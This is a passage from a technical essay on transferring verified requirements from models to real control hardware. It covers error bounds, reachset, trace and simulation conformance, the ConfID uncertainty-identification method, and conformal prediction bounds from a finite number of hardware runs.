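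Georgiou and Smith extended the gap metric to nonlinear systems in 1997, and *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*, by French and Bian, develops their theory further. For nonlinear systems, the margin generally depends on the size of the disturbances, so a loop may tolerate a given model error in a light wind but not in a strong one.

The margin can also be zero for a loop that works. In an example from French and Bian, the plant is ẏ = θy + u, with an unknown positive θ, and the controller u = −ky raises its gain k at the rate αy² until the output settles. Any disturbance, however small, makes the output grow until k reaches θ, so the response doesn't shrink with the disturbance. The ratio of response to disturbance is therefore unbounded, and the original theory gives a margin of zero because it defines the margin as the inverse of the largest ratio. French and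 Bian fix this by allowing a constant response in addition to one proportional to the disturbance.

### How fast the error can grow

To transfer a requirement such as "stay 0.40 m from the wall for five seconds" from the model to the hardware, we need a bound on the distance between their closed-loop traces. The model's closed loop is ẋ = f(x), where f includes the controller. The hardware runs the same controller and follows ẏ = f(y) + d(t), where the model error d has size at most δ. Both start from the same state, and e is the distance between x and y.

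Suppose that f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all states. Then e grows at a rate of at most Le + δ. Solving this with e = 0 at the start gives

e(t) ≤ (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

where the e on the right is the base of natural logarithms.

If the loop is contracting instead, any two of its runs approach each other at a rate of at least λ. This is incremental stability applied to the whole loop, so, as in Girard's bound, e changes at a rate of at most −λe + δ, and

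e(t) ≤ (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)) ≤ δ/λ.

If δ = 0.05 m/s and L = λ = 1 per second, the growth bound is 7.4 m after 5 s and the contraction bound is 0.05 m. The growth bound exceeds the hypothetical cart's 0.40 m of clearance after 2.2 s, whereas the contraction bound leaves at least 0.35 m for as long as the cart runs.

Both bounds can apply to the same loop. For example, ẋ = −x has L = 1 and contracts at rate 1. Its error never exceeds 0.05 m, so the growth bound is too large by a factor of almost 150. The Lipschitz constant is the same for ẋ = −x, which pulls runs together, and ẋ = x, which drives them apart.

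A neural controller makes this worse. Let the plant be ẋ = F(x, u) and the controller u = κ(x). If F changes by at most Lₓ per unit of state and Lᵤ per unit of command, and κ changes by at most L_κ per unit of state, then

L = Lₓ + Lᵤ · L_κ

is a valid constant for the loop. The easiest bound on L_κ multiplies the largest stretching factors of the network's layers, for the usual activation functions that don't stretch anything themselves. With six layers that each stretch some direction by a factor of 2, the product is 64, even if no input is stretched the most by all six.

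If Lᵤ is 1 and Lₓ is negligible, the growth bound then exceeds 0.40 m after a tenth of a second. A more careful calculation might reduce 64 to 10, but it would still treat a strong corrective response as a source of error, so the bound tends to be worse for controllers that correct errors quickly.

Wafi gives a stability test for neural controllers that uses the network's Lipschitz constant, L_κ, and holds for any constant delay. For a plant with one state, ẋ = −ax + bu, the test is |b| · L_κ < a, so the network's feedback has to be weaker than the plant's own tendency to return to rest. For Wafi's stable example plant, L_κ would have to be below about 0.26. The test can't cover a plant that isn't stable without the controller, and Wafi calls it conservative.

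Contraction gives much better bounds but is harder to prove, because it must hold for the whole loop, including the network, throughout the region the hardware may reach. For ẋ = x + κ(x), the network's output κ(x) must fall by at least 1 + λ for each unit increase in x. Where the output levels off or the motor reaches its limit, runs move apart again. In loops with several state variables, often only a weighted distance between runs shrinks steadily, and converting the bound back to metres multiplies δ/λ by a constant that can be large.

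Both bounds also assume that d stays below δ however the loop behaves. The lagged hardware is unstable under unit feedback, even though the simple plant contracts at a rate of 101 per second and the contraction bound therefore predicts a deviation of at most δ/101. The hardware's error comes from commands arriving late, so it increases when the command changes faster. A test with slowly changing commands would have given a small δ, but the closed loop produces rapidly changing ones, and d grows with the oscillation.

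### Building a conformant loop from conformant parts

Engineers often compare components separately, the plant on one test bench and the controller software on another. A small-gain argument can combine the results. Suppose that, for equal inputs, the outputs of the hardware plant and its model differ by at most ε_P, and that each unit of difference between their inputs adds at most G_P. Let ε_C and G_C be the same quantities for the controller as implemented and as verified. In the loop, the largest differences in output and command satisfy

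Δy ≤ ε_P + G_P · Δu and Δu ≤ ε_C + G_C · Δy.

If G_P · G_C < 1, substituting one into the other gives

Δy ≤ (ε_P + G_P · ε_C) / (1 − G_P · G_C).

For the two carts with different drag, ε_P is 0.091 m/s and G_P is 1. If both run identical controllers with K = 0.5, the bound is 0.18 m/s, three times the 0.061 m/s that follows from the equation for e. With K = 4, the product of the gains is 4 and the argument gives no bound, although the true difference is at most 0.018 m/s. Gains, like the Lipschitz constant, ignore direction, so the bound must also cover a miswired controller that speeds the cart up when it is already going too fast, for which 0.18 m/s would be right.

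Abbas and Fainekos give a small-gain theorem for (τ, ε)-closeness in feedback loops. They combine a simulation function for the plant and another for the controller into one for the loop, for instance by taking the larger of the two values. If the theorem's conditions hold, the model loop can match the hardware loop with a value error no larger than the larger of the two components' value errors, and a time error no larger than the smaller of their time errors.

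For the errors not to build up at all, the conditions have to be strict. Inside a loop, a component receives only what the other component sends. This restricts the hardware, so that the model has fewer behaviours to match, but it also restricts the model's possible responses. Abbas and Fainekos measure the restriction on the hardware with a function g(x) ≥ x and the restrictions on the model's two components with functions γ₁(x) and γ₂(x), which are at most x. The small-gain condition is

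g(γ₁(x)) ≥ x and g(γ₂(x)) ≥ x for all x,

so what the model gains from the restriction on the hardware must make up for what it loses.

Abbas and Fainekos say that the conditions defining these functions are hard to check. They suggest a simpler choice, γ(x) = kx, where k is the smallest value of a component's simulation function divided by its largest. But if the component and its model can ever agree exactly, the smallest value may well be zero. Then γ is zero everywhere, and no g satisfies the condition. The theorem describes well what composition requires, but it does not yet give engineers a procedure they could apply to a neural controller and a real car.

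### Runs with the controller that will be used

The most direct evidence about a closed loop comes from running the hardware and the model each in its own loop, with the same controller, starting state and reference signal. If the hardware's recorded commands are instead replayed into the model, even a perfect model of an unstable plant such as ẏ = y + 100u can look inaccurate, because any small error in the measured starting state keeps growing, whereas in a stabilizing closed loop it dies out.

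The engineers also have to sample fast enough. The simple and lagged plants differ most, as measured by the ν-gap, at about ten cycles a second. Samples taken every 0.1 s can't represent frequencies above five cycles a second, so they would miss or distort this difference however many runs the engineers made.

If engineers later retrain the controller, the distance they measured between closed-loop traces no longer applies. Suppose the simple plant is the model, the lagged plant is the hardware, and the first controller has a feedback gain of 0.2. Both loops are stable and settle at the same value, 4.8% short of the target. In the model, raising the gain to 1 cuts this shortfall to 1% with no drawback, so training on the model would favour the higher gain. On the hardware, the higher gain makes the loop unstable. The runs with the old controller were all accurate and would not have shown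 this instability directly.

Retraining the controller doesn't change the ν-gap between the plants. A bound δ on the model error also still holds, provided that it covers the states and commands that the new controller produces, including how quickly the commands change. The closed-loop proof and the constants b, L and λ depend on the controller, so engineers have to redo the proof and recompute the constants. They also need new hardware runs, at least enough to check that the loop stays within the conditions under which they measured δ.

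Allowing for δ when designing the new controller can help. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) compares two controllers in the physics simulator PyBullet, which stands in for the hardware. A state variable left its permitted range under the controller designed from the mathematical model alone, but stayed inside it under the controller designed to allow for model error.

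In a layered controller, whether engineers must measure the model error again depends on which layer changes. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) models a four-legged robot as a unicycle that moves at a commanded speed and turning rate. A low-level loop running 1,000 times a second makes the legs carry out those commands, and the measured gap between the unicycle model and the robot includes the loop's effect. Because the gap is defined over all permitted commands, engineers can retrain the planner that issues them without measuring the gap again, as long as the new commands stay within the permitted set. If they retrain the low-level loop, they need new measurements even if the planner stays the same.

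## Enlarging a model until it contains the measured traces

The cart with 10% too much drag obeys ẋ = −1.1x + u, while its model obeys ẋ = −x + u. Instead of bounding the distance between the two, engineers can add a disturbance to the model:

ẋ = −x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.091.

The limit on w is the largest value that the hardware's extra drag of 0.1x can reach. If w equals −0.1x at every moment, the enlarged model behaves exactly like the hardware under the same commands, so a requirement proved for the enlarged model holds for the hardware without subtracting a margin.

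The disturbance is inside the loop, so the proof accounts for the controller's corrections. With u = 4(r − x), the enlarged model's speed stays within 0.018 m/s of the original model's. The small-gain argument gave no bound in this case.

On a real machine, engineers don't know that the extra drag is 0.1x, so they choose the size of w from recordings. If w is too small, the hardware can do something the model can't, and if w is too large, the proof may fail.

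### Reachset, trace and simulation conformance

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, a November 2026 paper by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, defines three ways for a model to contain the hardware's behaviour. Each must hold for every permitted test case, which consists of a planned initial state and a planned sequence of inputs.

- Reachset conformance: at each time step, every output that the hardware can have is one that the model can have at that step.
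- Trace conformance: every output trace of the hardware is an output trace of the model.
- Simulation conformance: every trace of the hardware's states and outputs together is also a trace of the model's states and outputs.

Simulation conformance implies trace conformance, which implies reachset conformance. Rausch and Oehlerking point out in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (2018) that the definitions of reachset and trace conformance differ only in the order of two quantifiers. Trace conformance requires a single model trace to match the hardware at every step, while reachset conformance allows a different model trace to match it at each step.

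A pendulum shows the difference between reachset and trace conformance. It hangs at rest with no torque, and the only uncertainty is a jolt at the start that shifts its angle by a or −a without giving it any speed. In the model, the angle is then a at both of the next two steps, or −a at both. The reachable set is {−a, a} at each step, so each value in the sequence (a, −a) is reachable at its step, but the model can't produce the whole sequence. Hardware that jumps from a to −a would be reachset-conformant but not trace-conformant. The requirement "the angle never exceeds a" would transfer to it, but "the pendulum stays on the side it was pushed to" would not.

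| Relation | What engineers have to measure | What transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset | Outputs | Outputs that the model cannot reach are out of the hardware's reach too; so are properties in reachset temporal logic, which describes reachable sets instead of single traces |
| Trace | Outputs | Also STL and other linear-time requirements on outputs |
| Simulation | Outputs and all state variables | Also requirements on states |

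"Always stay 0.40 m from the wall" needs only reachset conformance to transfer to the hardware. "Stop within 3 s" also transfers if, at some moment before the deadline, the model's reachable set contains only stopped carts. But suppose the cart has to stop briefly at some point in the first 3 s and then drive on. If the model carts stop at different times, so that at every moment at least one of them is moving, a hardware cart that never stops can match a moving model cart at each moment. Only trace conformance would rule this out.

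None of the relations guarantees that stability transfers. Rausch and Oehlerking note that even the classical simulation relation needs an added continuity condition to guarantee it.

The distinctions matter here because adding a disturbance makes the model nondeterministic.

### From road vehicles to a robot arm

Althoff and Dolan introduced reachset conformance in 2012 to verify road vehicles with simplified models, according to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026). Roehm and colleagues defined it formally in 2016. Their 2019 survey, *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, compares the available conformance relations and advises on which to use. The version included in Rausch and Oehlerking's report recommends reachset conformance for plain safety requirements, because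 a stricter relation makes a conformant model harder to find and brings no benefit.

Rausch and Oehlerking also describe an early algorithm for enlarging a model. It represents the possible disturbances by a zonotope, a set whose points we reach by moving from a centre a limited distance back or forth along each of several fixed vectors, called generators. The algorithm starts with no disturbance and computes the model's reachable sets. If a measurement lies outside one of them, the algorithm adds a generator pointing roughly from the set towards the measurement and recomputes the sets. Engineers used this method to find conformant models for each of four manoeuvres of a test car, and one model that was conformant to all the recordings. An earlier method had produced conformant models for only two manoeuvres, with very large reachable sets.

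Later methods replaced this trial and error with optimization. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes convex programs that find the smallest disturbance set from linear programs that find the disturbance set that produces the smallest reachable sets. Minimizing the reachable sets is more useful for verification, because a small disturbance can have a large effect on the output a few steps later. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) also minimizes the reachable sets, and represents the uncertainty in the initial state and the inputs with zonotopes.

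In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) applied a linear program to a real Schunk robot arm with six joints. They recorded 33 minutes of motion at 250 samples per second and treated nearly every sample as the start of a new test case. This gave 497,880 overlapping cases for each joint, and the computation took seconds.

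They compared several models of each joint. The simplest contained only the mechanics, and the most detailed also included a one-sample delay in each direction and the observer, the algorithm that estimates the joint's speed from its measured position. A better nominal model needs a smaller disturbance to cover the remaining mismatch with the measurements. For the first joint, going from the simplest model to the most detailed shrank the reachable sets by a factor of about 15 and reduced the disturbance in acceleration from 2.2 to 0.76 rad/s².

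Liu and colleagues then optimized a controller for each model and ran it on the arm. Without the delay in the model, the optimization produced feedback gains so high that the real arm became unstable. On the first joint, the position gain was about 27 times the gain from the most detailed model. Only the models with delay led to usable controllers. Their reachable sets grew very large at high gains, so the optimization kept the gains lower.

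This is the same failure as the lagged plant's, but on a real machine and with an enlarged model that contained all the recordings. Liu and colleagues say it happened because reachset conformance does not transfer stability and because the recorded motions had not excited the dynamics that the new controller did. Their remedy is to run each new controller on the arm, add the recordings to the data and repeat until the new recordings already fit the model. That works, but each controller's first run takes place before anyone knows whether the model covers it.

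### How ConfID chooses the uncertainty

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* presents ConfID, a method that handles all three relations with almost the same linear program.

1. Start with a nominal model x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) with output y(k) = g(x(k), u(k)), from physics or from earlier data. ConfID doesn't change f or g, though both have to be twice continuously differentiable.
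2. Choose templates, which are matrices of generators that fix where uncertainty may enter and in which directions. Each generator gets an unknown scaling factor αᵢ ≥ 0. For the pendulum there are five factors: for the initial angle, the initial speed, the torque, a jolt to the angle at each step, and the sensor noise.
3. For each recording, run the nominal model with the planned inputs, and subtract its outputs from the measured ones. Call the differences d.
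4. Linearize the model around that run. A deviation of βᵢ along each generator then changes the outputs by Mβ, where the matrix M comes from the derivatives of f and g and from the templates.
5. Require d = Mβ and |βᵢ| ≤ αᵢ for every recording, and find the α that minimizes γ₁α₁ + γ₂α₂ + … . Each weight γᵢ measures how much a unit of αᵢ enlarges the reachable output sets.

All the constraints are linear in α and β, so a standard solver finds the optimum. The conformance relation determines how the deviations allowed by β may be chosen to reproduce the recordings. For reachset conformance, each time step may have its own set of deviations, covering the run from the start to that step. For trace conformance, one set of deviations has to reproduce the whole recording. For simulation conformance, ConfID cuts the recording into single steps, restarts the model from each measured state and requires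 it to reach the next one. Checking single steps is enough because the state contains everything about the past that affects future behavior.

A small hypothetical case can be solved by hand. The model cart is parked at 0. The hardware's measured position is 0 at first, then 0.03 m, then −0.01 m. The model allows a disturbance w that shifts the cart at each step and sensor noise v:

p(k+1) = p(k) + w(k), y(k) = p(k) + v(k).

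Without noise, reachset conformance requires |w| up to 0.03 m. A shift of 0.03 m reaches the first position, and a different sequence of shifts can reach −0.01 m at the second step. Trace conformance requires 0.04 m, because the same cart has to move from 0.03 m to −0.01 m in one step. Simulation conformance also requires 0.04 m.

If noise is allowed too, the optimum for reachset and trace conformance becomes 0.03 m of noise and no disturbance. Noise enlarges the reachable sets less because, unlike a disturbance, it doesn't carry over to later steps. The quantity minimized is the sum of the sets' half-widths at the two later steps, which is 0.06 m for 0.03 m of noise and 0.09 m for 0.03 m of disturbance. Simulation conformance takes the measured positions to be the cart's true states, so it still needs a disturbance of 0.04 m, which gives a sum of 0.12 m.

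Because of linearization error, the linearized model may reach a recorded output that the nonlinear model can't. ConfID therefore computes an enclosure of this error at each step and adds an extra disturbance that can cancel any error in the enclosure. With this disturbance, the nonlinear model can reach every output that the linearized model can. Linear models don't need this step.

### Coverage and size in the experiments

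The paper tests ConfID on a simulated pendulum that is 5% longer than its model, a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane that is 5% heavier than its model, and recordings from a KUKA KR300 industrial robot. Each experiment used 200 test cases to identify a model and 100 new ones to test it, and was repeated with 50 random selections. Coverage is the share of new test cases that the model reproduces under a given relation.

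One comparison method, the residual box, puts a box around the nominal model's prediction errors and rescales it with recordings held back for that purpose. For the quadrotor, the averages were as follows, with set sizes relative to ConfID's reachset-conformant model:

| Method and relation it aimed for | Coverage of traces | Coverage under simulation conformance | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfID, reachset | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
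| ConfID, trace | 97% | 0% | 1.01 |
| ConfID, simulation | 100% | 98% | 1.67 |
| Residual box, trace | 91% | 0% | 1.30 |
| Residual box, simulation | 100% | 97% | 1.75 |

The reachset-conformant model did what it was built to do, enclosing the outputs in at least 90% of the new test cases in all 50 repetitions. The zeros in the first row show that it couldn't reproduce any new trace, just as a parked cart with shifts of up to 0.03 m can be at either measured position but can't get from one to the other. The pendulum results showed the same pattern.

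These results weaken the advice to use reachset conformance for plain safety requirements. Here the trace-conformant model's sets were only 1% larger, and it lets engineers transfer far more properties to the real system. With 20 time steps and 200 quadrotor test cases, the trace program took about 5 seconds on average, while the reachset program took 98 because its separate deviations for every step add many unknowns. Simulation conformance made the sets two-thirds larger.

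The residual box did worse on the quadrotor, covering fewer traces with larger sets. Its coverage was also less dependable, falling below 90% in up to 16 of the 50 repetitions. On the pendulum, both methods covered about 98% of new traces, so the other method's advantage depends on the system.

In the two simulated systems, most of the uncertainty entered where the templates allowed it, which favours ConfID. On the robot, which is a harder test, the models for reachset and trace conformance enclosed the outputs in about 98% of new test cases, with sets of equal size. But each test case lasted only five steps of 0.1 s. The recordings had also been low-pass filtered, so the result applies to the filtered motion, and the robot could still have fast vibrations that the filter removed.

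A separate quadrotor experiment tested the models with and without compensation for linearization error, while scaling the disturbances from a quarter of their usual size to four times that size. With compensation, the models reproduced every test case used to identify them and about 95% of new ones. Without it, coverage under simulation conformance fell from about 90% at the smallest disturbances to 70% at the largest. Coverage under the other two relations fell much less, to about 93% of new cases, because deviations from the whole run can make up for most of the error. Compensation enlarged the sets by 7% at the smallest disturbances and 30% at the largest.

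### Uncertainty that the hardware does not have

An enlarged model can contain every recorded trace and still be useless for verification. Rausch and Oehlerking observe that models that permit all kinds of behaviour conform to many observations but give extremely conservative verification results. In an extreme case, the cart whose motor is wired backwards, the speed can differ from the model's by almost 2 m/s, so adding a sensor-noise term of 2 m/s would make the model contain the cart's measured speeds. The verifier would then have to allow for a cart at full speed in either direction, whatever the controller does.

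Sensor noise can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a sensor reports a cart's position every 10 ms with an error of up to 1 mm. Even if the cart follows its model perfectly, the error can change by 2 mm from one sample to the next, so simulation conformance requires a disturbance of up to 2 mm per step. The real errors cancel out over time, but the enlarged model also contains carts that move 2 mm in the same direction at every step. These carts drift 0.20 m in one second and the full 0.40 m of clearance in two. A feedback loop that contracts at a rate of 1 per second would limit the drift to about 0.20 m, which is still half the clearance.

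Trace conformance with a separate noise term avoids the drift, but the proof applies to measured positions. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 mm, a proof that its reading stays above 0.400 m guarantees only that the true distance stays above 0.399 m. This correction is small for a good sensor, but it requires knowing the sensor's error from another source. The scaling factors don't supply it, because the linear program puts the uncertainty wherever it enlarges the sets least. In the pendulum experiments, the factor for the initial speed was zero every time.

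Liu and colleagues needed the initial speeds of the robot arm's joints but could measure only positions. They obtained smaller disturbances when they estimated the speeds by filtering the recordings afterwards than when they used the estimates the observer made during the runs. The arm and its motions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the estimates.

A disturbance set is also usually larger than most moments require, because it has to fit the worst moment of the worst run. If a wheel crosses a cable once, the model must allow for a jolt of that size at every step, in whichever direction does the most harm. Engineers can leave out that recording, but then the proof doesn't cover driving over cables. Verification tools may add to the excess by enclosing linearization error that ConfID has already allowed for in the model.

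Templates can also be too narrow. If the pendulum's templates include torque and sensor noise but no jolt to the angle, the next angle must equal the current one plus the speed multiplied by the time step. If even one pair of measured states breaks this rule, the simulation program has no solution, however large the scaling factors are. This failure is useful because it shows that the templates or the equations are wrong. For reachset and trace conformance, a noise term on every output prevents the failure, because enough noise can reproduce any recording. Unusually large scaling factors are then the only sign of a bad model.

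Adding generators everywhere increases the number of scaling factors, which weakens the statistical guarantee for unseen runs. For the KUKA robot, the paper therefore used only 7 factors for reachset and trace conformance and 13 for simulation conformance. Full templates would have needed at least 24.

The robot's friction caused a different problem. The model uses the term tanh(20v) to describe how friction changes when a joint reverses direction, where v is the joint's speed in radians per second. This term rises steeply from almost −1 to almost 1 around v = 0. ConfID computes its enclosure of the linearization error from the largest second derivative, about 308, and the square of the range of speeds. If v is uncertain by ±1 rad/s around zero, the enclosure allows an error of 154, although the true error of the linearized term is at most 19. The extra disturbance that compensates for this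 error widens the range of speeds at the next step, which makes the next enclosure even larger.

For the robot models identified for simulation conformance, the enclosures diverged when the test ran over several steps, so their coverage of outputs and traces could be checked only for the linearized model. To keep the other two programs from diverging, the paper left torque uncertainty out of their templates, but the enclosures still diverged in one of the 50 repetitions. This omission is a limitation because the robot's motors may well not deliver exactly the commanded torque. Tighter enclosures would help, and engineers can also verify the linearized model directly, since it needs no compensation to contain the recordings.

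### Joining enlarged parts

The parts of a large machine come from several suppliers, and engineers would like to enlarge the model of each part separately. Lützow and colleagues state that reachset conformance still holds when conformant parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, provided that the feedback takes at least one time step. Unlike the small-gain argument, this result doesn't depend on the parts' gains. If a machine has three parts with four versions of each, engineers need to study 12 parts instead of 64 complete machines.

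The result depends on what the models pass to each other. In one example, the first part is the jolted pendulum. Its model produces (a, a) or (−a, −a), while the hardware produces (a, −a) or (−a, a). The second part subtracts the previous angle from the current one, and its model is exact. Both models are reachset-conformant. At the second step, the connected hardware outputs 2a or −2a. If the second model receives only sequences that the first can produce, it always outputs 0 at that step, so the connected model doesn't contain the hardware.

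There are two ways to fix this. One is to have the second model accept any sequence whose individual values lie in the first model's reachable sets, which makes the result more conservative. The other is to require trace conformance for each part. The first model can then produce exactly the sequence that the real first part produces, so the second model receives the same input as the real second part. The same argument applies to each later part and, one time step at a time, to parts connected in a feedback loop. Since trace conformance had so little drawback in ConfID's experiments, it seems the better choice for parts that engineers plan to connect.

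Lützow and colleagues tried their method on a car brake mounted on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from 100 km/h, with the brake cold, hot, wet or corroded. A single deterministic model fitted to six of the recordings predicted pressure with far larger errors than models fitted to each recording alone. The enlarged version of that model contained all six recordings and the two they had held back. This was an easy test, since the two held-back stops were dry and the six included wet and corroded brakes.

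They then treated the hydraulic unit as a sealed component from a supplier. A small neural network with added uncertainty predicted the brake pressure from the commanded pressure, and a separately identified friction model predicted the torque from the brake pressure. The connected model contained all eight torque recordings. The problem with sequences doesn't arise here, because the torque at each step depends only on the pressure at that step. But the reachable sets were wider than those of the model calibrated as a whole, partly because each part had to allow for its own worst case and partly because the network was built without any knowledge of the hydraulics.

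Lützow and colleagues also doubled the gain of the pressure controller inside the hydraulic unit, which is part of the plant in this model. The new pressure was partly outside the old reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 s into the recording. They updated the uncertainty with a single new recording, keeping at least 99% of the old disturbance set. The allowance for how quickly the pressure follows its command rose from 1.30 to 1.71, and the allowance for the torque reading rose from 0.27 to 0.73. The updated model contains the new recording by construction, so this is no evidence that it will contain the next stop.

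Before any new recordings exist, they suggest enlarging the old disturbance set by a margin based on engineering judgment, which they acknowledge gives no statistical guarantee. Even for the original model, with six recordings and six scaling factors, their bound guarantees an average coverage of only 14% for new stops under the same conditions. They say practical use would need considerably more test cases and more varied commands.

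## Bounding the error from a finite number of hardware runs

The number of runs engineers need depends on what they want to guarantee about the next one. Suppose they make k paired runs of the cart and its model, drawing the starting positions and commands at random from the distribution they expect in use. Each pair yields one distance, such as the largest position error during the run. These k distances are enough to bound the distance on a new run, even if nobody knows the hardware's equations.

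### The rank of the next run

The method needs one assumption, that the k measured distances and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. If there are no ties, the new distance is then equally likely to be the smallest of the k + 1, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. It is at most the pth smallest measured distance exactly when it is among the p smallest of all k + 1, which has probability p/(k + 1). To make this at least 1 − δ, we choose the rank

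p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only raise the probability.

For k = 19 and δ = 5%, p is 19, so the largest of 19 distances bounds a new one with probability 95%. The largest of 99 does so with probability 99%. If the largest of the cart's 19 distances is 0.21 m, the proved clearance of 0.40 m becomes a clearance of at least 0.19 m on the next hardware run, with probability at least 95%. With only 18 runs, p would still be 19, but there would be no 19th distance. A finite bound requires at least (1 − δ)/δ runs.

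This is conformal prediction. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in control engineering. The method works for any distribution of distances and any model, though a poor model gives a large bound.

The guarantee covers a single new run. The largest distance in k test runs bounds the distances in all of the next m runs only if the largest of all k + m distances comes from a test run, which has probability k/(k + m). After 99 test runs, a cart has only about an even chance of staying within the bound on all of its next 100 runs. Raising that chance to 99% requires 9,900 test runs.

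### Coverage and confidence

The 99% coverage from 99 runs is an average over all the data sets that engineers might have collected. The bound covers almost every new run if the data set contains a very bad run, but fewer than 99% of new runs if it happens to contain no bad ones. Engineers have one data set and can't tell which kind it is.

Coverage is the probability that the bound computed from the collected data holds for a new run. Confidence is the probability that the collected data gave a bound with at least the stated coverage.

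Let q be the distance that only 1% of runs exceed. The largest of k measured distances has a true coverage below 99% only if all k distances are below q, which happens with probability 0.99ᵏ. For 99 runs this probability is 37%, so the true coverage reaches 99% in only about 63% of data sets. Reducing the 37% to 1% takes 459 runs.

| Coverage | Runs needed for this coverage on average | Runs needed at 95% confidence | Runs needed at 99% confidence |
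|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

All of these use the largest distance. Engineers may prefer the second largest, so that one freak run doesn't determine the bound. They have to decide this beforehand, and 99% coverage at 99% confidence then takes 662 runs.

For other ranks, the coverage follows a beta distribution if the distances have a continuous distribution. Lindemann and colleagues also give simpler formulas, one of which raises the level 1 − δ by √(ln(1/β)/2k) to obtain a confidence of 1 − β. This formula is convenient when runs are easy to collect, but for 99% coverage at 99% confidence it gives no finite bound with fewer than about 23,200 runs. A sharper formula for small δ still needs about 2,600, so the exact calculation is well worth the effort on hardware.

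### When the data fix several numbers

A conformal bound is a single number, whereas ConfID, which enlarges a model until it reproduces the recordings, fits several scaling factors at once. Each factor adds another way the model can fit the existing recordings but not the next one.

Suppose there are d factors and n recorded test cases, and imagine fitting the factors to these and one new case together. The optimum normally rests on at most d cases, in the sense that removing any other case leaves it unchanged. If the new case is not one of those d, the n old cases alone would have given the same factors, so the fitted model already reproduces the new case. All n + 1 cases are equally likely to be among the d, so the average coverage is at least

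1 − d/(n + 1).

With six recordings and six factors, this gives 1 − 6/7, which is the 14% for the car brake.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* takes this bound from scenario theory, which studies optimization problems whose constraints are random samples. The theory also gives a bound for the data in hand. The coverage is at least 1 − ε with a confidence of at least

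1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. For d = 1, both formulas reduce to those for the largest of n distances.

The paper's pendulum has five factors for reachset and trace conformance. With 500 recorded traces, coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces. By the same formula, 99% coverage at 99% confidence takes 1,157 traces for five factors and 459 for one factor.

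The theory requires a convex problem with a unique optimum. ConfID's linear program meets this requirement once it has a rule for breaking ties. The theory's bound can be pessimistic because the optimum may depend on fewer than d cases. For the pendulum, it depended on 2.2 to 2.7 cases on average. Engineers can count these cases after the fit to get a tighter bound.

Alternatively, one can fit the factors on part of the data and then rescale them all by one number, chosen by conformal prediction on the rest. For the quadrotor, which has 16 factors, fitting on all 200 test cases gives at least 90% coverage with 86% confidence. Fitting on 188 cases and rescaling on the other 12 guarantees about the same average coverage, but the confidence in at least 90% coverage falls to 1 − 0.9¹² = 72%, because it depends on only 12 cases.

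### Stochastic conformance

Qin and colleagues turn a bound of this kind into a definition of conformance for systems that behave randomly. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the output traces of two systems under the same random input, which may include the starting state, disturbances and unknown parameters such as a mass. The systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if

Prob( d(Y₁, Y₂) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where d is any distance between traces. Conformal prediction estimates ε directly from paired runs.

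Their transfer theorem extends the subtraction of Hε to this case. If the model's margin is at least c with probability 1 − δ′, the hardware's margin is at least c − Hε with probability 1 − δ − δ′. The proof uses the subtraction theorem, which applies unless the model's margin is below c, with probability at most δ′, or the distance exceeds ε, with probability at most δ. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most δ + δ′, whether or not the two events are independent.

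If a proof covers every trace of the model, δ′ is zero, and only the hardware runs contribute to the failure probability. If engineers had instead simulated the model and found a margin of 0.40 m in 95% of runs, they could guarantee a margin of 0.19 m on the hardware in only 90% of runs. The failure probability δ doesn't grow with the number of requirements, because all the requirements rely on the same bound.

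Qin and colleagues tested the theorem on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle as a moving point. It had to pass through 50 target regions on schedule, starting from a random place and with random noise. They compared two controllers, using δ = 5% and 1,000 new pairs to check the coverage:

| Paired runs | Bound on largest pointwise error | New pairs within that bound | Bound on Skorokhod distance |
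|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.783 | 98.7% | 0.672 |
| 1,000 | 0.716 | 95.6% | 0.672 |
| 2,000 | 0.712 | 95.2% | 0.665 |
| 3,000 | 0.712 | 95.2% | 0.662 |

The conformal bounds held as guaranteed, and using more than 1,000 runs brought little improvement. Transferring the guarantee from one controller to another was less successful. The first controller had a margin of at least 0.30 in 95% of runs, so the theorem guarantees only that the second has a margin of at least 0.30 − 0.71 = −0.41 in 90% of runs. The second controller's actual margin was at least 0.11 in 95% of runs. The paper's table correctly marks the theorem as valid here, but as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, the negative bound doesn't show that the second controller meets the requirement.

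The same thing happens in their lane-keeping study, which uses the driving simulator CARLA. The car must stay within 2.25 of the lane's centre, and the bound on the distance between the two controllers' traces is 1.88. The car starts anywhere up to 1 from the centre, so in 5% of runs it begins more than 0.95 away, and the margin that holds in 95% of runs can't exceed about 1.30. However well the first controller drives, subtracting 1.88 from that margin gives a negative number.

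In all four case studies, both systems were simulations that differed in their controllers. The studies test the statistics but provide no evidence about how much a model differs from real hardware.

### Tail risk

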